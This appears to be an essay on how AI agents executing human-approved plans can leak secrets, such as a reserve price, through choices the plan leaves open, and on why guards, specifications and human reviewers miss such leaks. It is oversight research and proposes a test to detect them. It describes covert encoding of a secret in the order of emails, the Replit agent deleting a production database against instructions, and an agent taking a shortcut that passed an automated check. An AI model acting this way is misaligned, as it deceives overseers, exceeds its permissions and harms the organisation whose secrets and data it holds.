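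An early analysis reported a leak because a program counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ, although the offered slots were identical. Pandey and colleagues treat this as a false positive, since their policy covers which slots the assistant offers and not its exact wording. That is reasonable for their purposes, but if the wording varied with the secret and the recipients could see it, they could still learn something about the secret.

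An honest assistant is unlikely to use a deliberate code, but it can still leak information carelessly, like the assistant that starts with the most likely suppliers to save time. It would probably explain its reasoning, but only if someone asked. Pandey and colleagues add that the same pattern of behaviour could come from a harmless way of breaking ties, an adversarial choice or an instruction planted by an attacker, and that a guard watching individual actions can't tell these apart.

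If the secret is safe because the assistant is honest, the manager is trusting the assistant, and approving the plan did not make the secret safer. Pandey and colleagues warn that such safety "may not survive the next model". A manager who reuses the approved plan with a different assistant would have to establish that trust again.

### Do such small leaks matter?

A few bits of information about a reserve price can be valuable, even though a few bits are worth very little in most settings. Suppose supplier A has costs of €1.4 million and believes that the reserve price is equally likely to be €1.95 million or €2.4 million. Ignoring the other bidders, a quote of €1.9 million is sure to succeed and brings a profit of €500,000. A quote of €2.3 million brings €900,000 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of €450,000, so A quotes €1.9 million.

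Suppose A can tell from the order of the emails which reserve price is real. A still quotes €1.9 million if the real price is the lower one, but quotes €2.3 million if it is the higher one. This single bit of information costs the company €400,000 in half of all cases, or €200,000 on average. Competition from the other suppliers would reduce this loss, but by less if they are the ones sharing information.

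Small leaks can also add up. If the company keeps the same reserve price for a series of purchases, 16 choices that reveal one bit each are enough to identify that price to the nearest €100. An agent that sends hundreds of messages a day makes far more choices than that.

However, the objection is right about many plans. Often there is no secret worth protecting, or nobody outside can see the choices, or nobody could make sense of them. An assistant with unrestricted access to email could also send the price directly to a supplier, and a company that hasn't prevented that has little reason to worry about the order of its requests. Preventing such a message is usually easy, since "no message states the price" is a safety property. Keeping the price from the agent until the requests have gone out is about as easy, and it prevents the agent from revealing the price through either a message or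 the order of requests, as long as the agent can't work out the price from something else.

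## Experiments on AI agents that follow plans and people who review them

Real agents are less reliable than the assistant discussed so far, which was mostly assumed to do exactly what the approved plan says. They drop, reorder and add steps, and the people who review their plans often miss problems.

### How closely agents follow their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models (Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B) on four collections of tasks. Two involved using websites, one repairing software, and one doing chores in a simulated home. Some agents worked without a plan, choosing one action at a time. Others received a plan the model had written, but nothing forced them to follow it. In a final set of runs, the model chose one of four planning styles, such as working through a fixed list or splitting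 the task into subgoals, and ordinary software made the agent work in that style.

Agents that could ignore their plans usually did so at some point. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every step that the researchers could score, in the declared order, though it could take other actions in between. The share of faithful runs ranged from 12% for Gemma on the software tasks to 68% for DeepSeek on WebArena, one of the website collections. Agents followed long plans least often. On WebArena, Qwen followed 59% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of plans with more than ten.

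Part of that drop occurs because longer plans have more steps that can go wrong. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right would complete 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of four-step plans and 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31% of eleven-step plans. The measured drop is steeper, perhaps because harder tasks need longer plans.

Enforcing the planning style raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. But for every model and collection, using the best single style throughout would have worked better than letting the model choose.

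Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and test the patch. Liu and colleagues compared this plan with no plan and with six variations. Two variations dropped a phase, two added to the plan, one moved the patch ahead of the reproduction test, and one reminded the agent of the plan every five steps.

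Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: how many of the planned phases occurred, how many first occurred in the right relative order, and how many of all the phases that appeared belonged to the plan. Suppose an agent finds the code and patches it, but writes no tests. Half of the phases occurred, half count as being in order, and the agent did nothing outside the plan, so its score is

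(½ · ½ · 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The models strayed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others, while DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases or changed their order. All four models fixed more faults with the standard plan than without it, and the reminders helped. The models did worse with a poor plan than with none. Removing a phase also hurt performance, even when the agent usually skipped that phase. A plan's wording can apparently affect how an agent handles details that the plan doesn't mention.

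Neither study scores how an agent fills in a step. If the step is to ask eight suppliers for quotes in any order, alphabetical order and the arithmetic code both get full marks. Even short plans leave a lot to fill in. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, human-written plans for website tasks had about three subgoals on average, and agents took about seven actions to carry them out. Someone who approved the subgoals wouldn't have seen those actions.

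### What settles a choice that the plan leaves open

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, studied how agents make one such choice. They selected 160 tasks, most of them in customer service for a shop or an airline, in which an agent had two useful pieces of information, A and B, to look up. The agent could read them in either order without changing the underlying data. For each task, the researchers prepared pairs of plans that were identical except for a phrase that put either A or B first. They ran each plan twice and also ran the task without a plan. With two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, this gave 3,200 short runs.

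On the shop tasks, Luna chose A in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, 84.9% when there was no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put B first. A researcher who only deleted the A-first plan would see A's share fall by 6 percentage points and might conclude that the agent pays little attention to plans. Replacing it with the B-first plan lowers A's share by 91 points. The "default trap" of the title is the mistake of relying on the first comparison, where the difference is small because the agent tends to choose A anyway.

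A follow-up experiment showed that such defaults can come from the order of a list. In 40 shop and airline tasks, A and B were the first and last entries in a customer's list of orders or reservations. Li and colleagues reversed the list and changed nothing else. Without a plan, the share of runs in which the agent chose A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. For Luna on the shop tasks, it fell from 97% to zero. When a plan said which entry to read first, the agents almost always followed it, with the list in either order.

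This is encouraging for a manager who wants to impose a fixed public rule such as alphabetical order, at least if agents treat a list of eight suppliers as they treat a choice between two records. It is less encouraging for a plan that says "in any order", because the assistant may follow the order of whatever list it receives. Suppose the company's database sorts suppliers by how close their last quotes came to the reserve price. An assistant that works down the list will leak information about the price even if it has never seen the price and has no reason to leak it. Sorting the list alphabetically before the assistant sees it would prevent the leak.

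Agents' results can also vary for no apparent reason. When Li and colleagues ran a plan twice with identical inputs, the two outcomes differed in up to 18% of cases, depending on the model, the type of task and the plan. So two different supplier lists at two different reserve prices would prove very little, because the assistant might have produced two different lists at the same price.

### Checking each action against a specification

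Agents can also do serious damage when they ignore an instruction. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's production database, although the user had told it not to make destructive changes without permission. In *RefineAct*, Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026) use this case to argue that something other than the agent should check each action before it happens. Their system, also called RefineAct, derives a specification from the user's instruction and refines it into steps.

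A language model turns the instruction into a formal goal with a list of constraints. A second model call breaks the goal into steps, each with a precondition that must hold before the step and a postcondition that holds after it. This call also lists dangerous inputs, such as a command that deletes every file. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a separate program compares it with these rules. The program can approve the action, ask the user to confirm it, send it back for revision or reject it.

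The paper's running example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." RefineAct produces two steps, checking the balance and making the transfer. If the agent tries to make the transfer first, the program blocks it because the balance isn't known yet. But the transfer's precondition requires only that the balance be known, not that it be above $1,000. If the account held $600, the transfer would pass this check, and the agent or the user would have to stop it.

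Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks with simulated tools. The share of tasks in which the agent committed a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The program sent back 292 of the agent's 1,081 proposed actions. In 198 of those cases, the agent came up with an acceptable action within three attempts. If it fails three times, it may carry out its last proposal anyway.

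It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the checks, because the comparison agents had neither checks nor a plan from RefineAct, and a good plan might have helped them even if nobody enforced it. The paper also names o1 as the agent's model in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another, although it says that both groups used equivalent models.

RefineAct's definition of a correct plan shows why it can't detect a leak through open choices. Let π be a plan, s₀ the starting state, sᵢ the state after i actions, G the goal and C the set of constraints. The plan is correct if

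G(π(s₀))  and  ∀i ∀c ∈ C :  c(sᵢ)

The first condition is that the final state meets the goal, and the second is that every constraint holds in every state along the way. Both concern the states of a single run, so the definition is a trace property, which every refinement preserves. Noninterference, by contrast, depends on comparing runs.

In the purchase from two suppliers, suppose the goal is that both suppliers have received a request, and the only constraint is that no message states the price. All four runs (0AB, 0BA, 1AB and 1BA) are then correct by this definition. The leaking assistant produces 0AB and 1BA, so ruling out that assistant would mean counting one of these runs as incorrect. Excluding 0AB would also rule out the harmless assistant that always starts with A, and excluding 1BA would rule out the one that always starts with B. Adding a history of earlier actions to each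 state wouldn't help, because the history would describe only that run.

RefineAct could still enforce a fixed order, for example by making "A has received a request" a precondition for writing to B. But a language model writes the preconditions, and if it has read the reserve price, the program may enforce an order that leaks the price.

### How people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people, recruited online, worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the assistant's plan before the assistant carried it out. Independently of that, about half could correct or replace each action during execution.

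The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges below cover the averages of the four groups.

| Task | Assistant's plan | Right about whether to trust the plan | Correct final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11–27% | 0–13% |
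| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 66–78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 36–52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 75–95% |
| Return flight | Correct | 82–90% | 90–98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 3–23% |

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. He et al. suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Participants who could edit the plans were no better at judging them, and their edits made the three correct plans worse on average. Editing helped a little with the currency exchanges, where the assistant had put two transactions into one step but could carry out only one action per step.

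The scoring makes participants look somewhat worse than they were. Despite the flaw in the credit card plan, the assistant got the right result about 70% of the time. Participants who trusted that plan were therefore usually right about the outcome, but the researchers counted their answer as wrong.

The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was faultless by the researchers' criteria, so they counted participants who trusted it as right. But one step was to select an itinerary from several suggestions, which meant the plan could be completed in acceptable or unacceptable ways, and the assistant often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request.

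Reviewing the assistant's actions helped here. The result was correct for 22–23% of participants who could intervene during execution, compared with 3–6% of those who couldn't. But more than three quarters of the reviewers still ended up with a wrong result, though they could have compared the itinerary with the request. A coded list of suppliers would be harder to catch because it contains no such mismatch.

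Across all the tasks, about a third of the plans with the top quality rating (235 of 717) led to a wrong result. In nearly half of these cases, the assistant got a detail of an action wrong, such as an amount or a date. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Participants also found it more tiring to take part in both planning and execution, and they were less confident about the stages they were involved in.

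People may be better at comparing plans than at judging a plan by itself. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people compare plans, using 126 users and 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models had written two plans for each question. Users said which plan they thought would help them more, then answered the question with one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers measured helpfulness by accuracy and speed, using a statistical model to correct for differences in skill.

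The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Users also did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected. They tended to prefer short plans, and an appealing phrase could mislead them. For a question about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to find the "biggest box office hit" over one to find "major films". Five of those who used the preferred plan typed its phrase into the search tool and reached an irrelevant page.

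Balepur and colleagues gave the same plans to an agent based on GPT-4o. Users' preferences predicted which plan would work better for the agent in 55% of maths questions and 49% of trivia questions. This result is closest to the manager's situation, although the users were choosing plans for themselves, not for an agent. The researchers had also checked the quality of every plan, so the two options may often have been about equally good. People would presumably do better at telling a good plan from a terrible one.

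### Showing people what the agent decided

If people can't judge a plan well in advance, they might still review what the agent did. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check.

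The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's work. The record of one run was enough to show that the agent had skipped a required calculation, but somebody had to read the record and know the method. Reading such records can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

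The laboratory also debated how much of the method to put into its instructions. Brief instructions leave more decisions to the agent, which may make them badly, but writing out every detail requires people to do much of the work they wanted to delegate. Designers face the same trade-off when they decide how many choices a specification should leave open.

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent achieves little unless that person understands the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. For example, a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it.

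Software could draw people's attention to the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight language models can do this. For one test, they deleted 484 requirements from the documentation of 100 software tasks but left the code unchanged. The models had to find behaviour in the code that the shortened documentation no longer specified, which meant finding choices it left open and seeing how somebody had settled them.

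The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, counting both missed requirements and false reports against a model. The eight models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 when they worked from the original material. Arranging the evidence into a graph of related behaviours raised the scores of seven of them, and the top score was 0.56. In a second test, the models read real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the decision behind the objection. With the graph, they found at least one correct piece of evidence in 37–61% of the sessions.

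The team also tried the method with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One research plan listed accuracy and recall as measures of success without specifying which mattered more. The monitor flagged this, and the user chose accuracy. A similar monitor might flag the order of the suppliers to the purchasing manager as an open choice, or it might omit the order because it looks unimportant. Even if the manager learned that the assistant had chosen the order, the manager still wouldn't know whether the choice depended on the price.

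Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built a side panel that lists, while an agent is still working, the decisions it has made without instructions. They had 16 people create web applications and videos with and without the panel. It helped participants notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. An assistant that sends hundreds of messages makes too many small choices for anyone to review this way.

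### A test that varies only the secret

The researchers varied the plan, its enforcement, the order of a list, or how much people could see and change. They measured whether agents followed plans, completed tasks and broke rules, and how well people judged the results. None of them changed a secret while keeping everything else the same, so an assistant that used the arithmetic code could do well on every measure.

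In their scheduling trial, Pandey and colleagues varied only the private reason, which is the right comparison, but they tested one model on one small choice. A test of plan approval would make the same comparison using a plan that a person has approved and that leaves many choices open.

In the purchasing example, the researchers would give the assistant the approved plan, the list of suppliers and one of two invented reserve prices, say €1,850,000 or €2,650,000. They would choose the price at random for each run and keep everything else the same, including the order of the list, the model's settings and the apparent date. Then they would record everything the suppliers could see, such as the order, wording and timing of the emails, and check whether any of it differed between the two prices.

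The results on reversed lists show why the order of the list has to stay the same. The date also has to be fixed, because the assistant could add it to the price before applying the arithmetic code. An accomplice who knows the date could still recover the price, but across runs with different dates, the order would vary at both prices and might seem random to the researchers. If the date is always the same, each price produces its own order every time, and the pattern is easy to see.

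Because agents also vary when nothing has changed, the researchers would need many runs at each price. Suppose they look at whether the assistant writes to A before B, which happens about half the time overall. Let d be the difference between the proportions at the two prices. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need approximately

n ≈ 4 / d²

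runs at each price. If A comes first in 60% of runs at one price and 40% at the other, d is 0.2 and about 100 runs at each price are enough. If the proportions are 52% and 48%, the researchers need about 2,500.

Eight suppliers form 28 pairs, so testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce one or two false alarms on average even if the assistant leaked nothing. The researchers could instead train a simple program on half of the runs to predict the price from everything the suppliers saw, then test it on the other half. With two equally common prices, a program with no useful information would be right about 50% of the time. If it were right 70% of the time over several hundred new runs, the assistant's visible choices must depend on the price.

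The researchers should also check that their method can detect a leak. They could instruct some assistants to use the arithmetic code and others to start with the suppliers most likely to meet the reserve price. If the guessing program fails on these assistants, its failure on an ordinary assistant is only weak evidence that the assistant doesn't leak. They could also give ordinary assistants a reason to leak by accident, such as access to past quotes and a request to finish quickly. An assistant with no use for the price when it chooses the order would probably pass, but that would be little evidence of how assistants behave in real purchases.

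To find out whether leaving the order open causes the leak, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a plan that requires alphabetical order. If the program can guess the price from the order under the first plan but not under the second, specifying the order has closed that leak. They should still check the wording and timing under the second plan, since the assistant could leak the price through those.

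Finally, the test could examine the approvers. Some managers would see only the plan, some would also see one finished list, and some would see two lists from the same assistant at different prices. All would have to say whether the list's order could reveal the reserve price. The second list might help people as much as a second run helped Pandey and colleagues' guard models. If the assistant behaves partly at random, though, the managers would need to see more than one list at each price.
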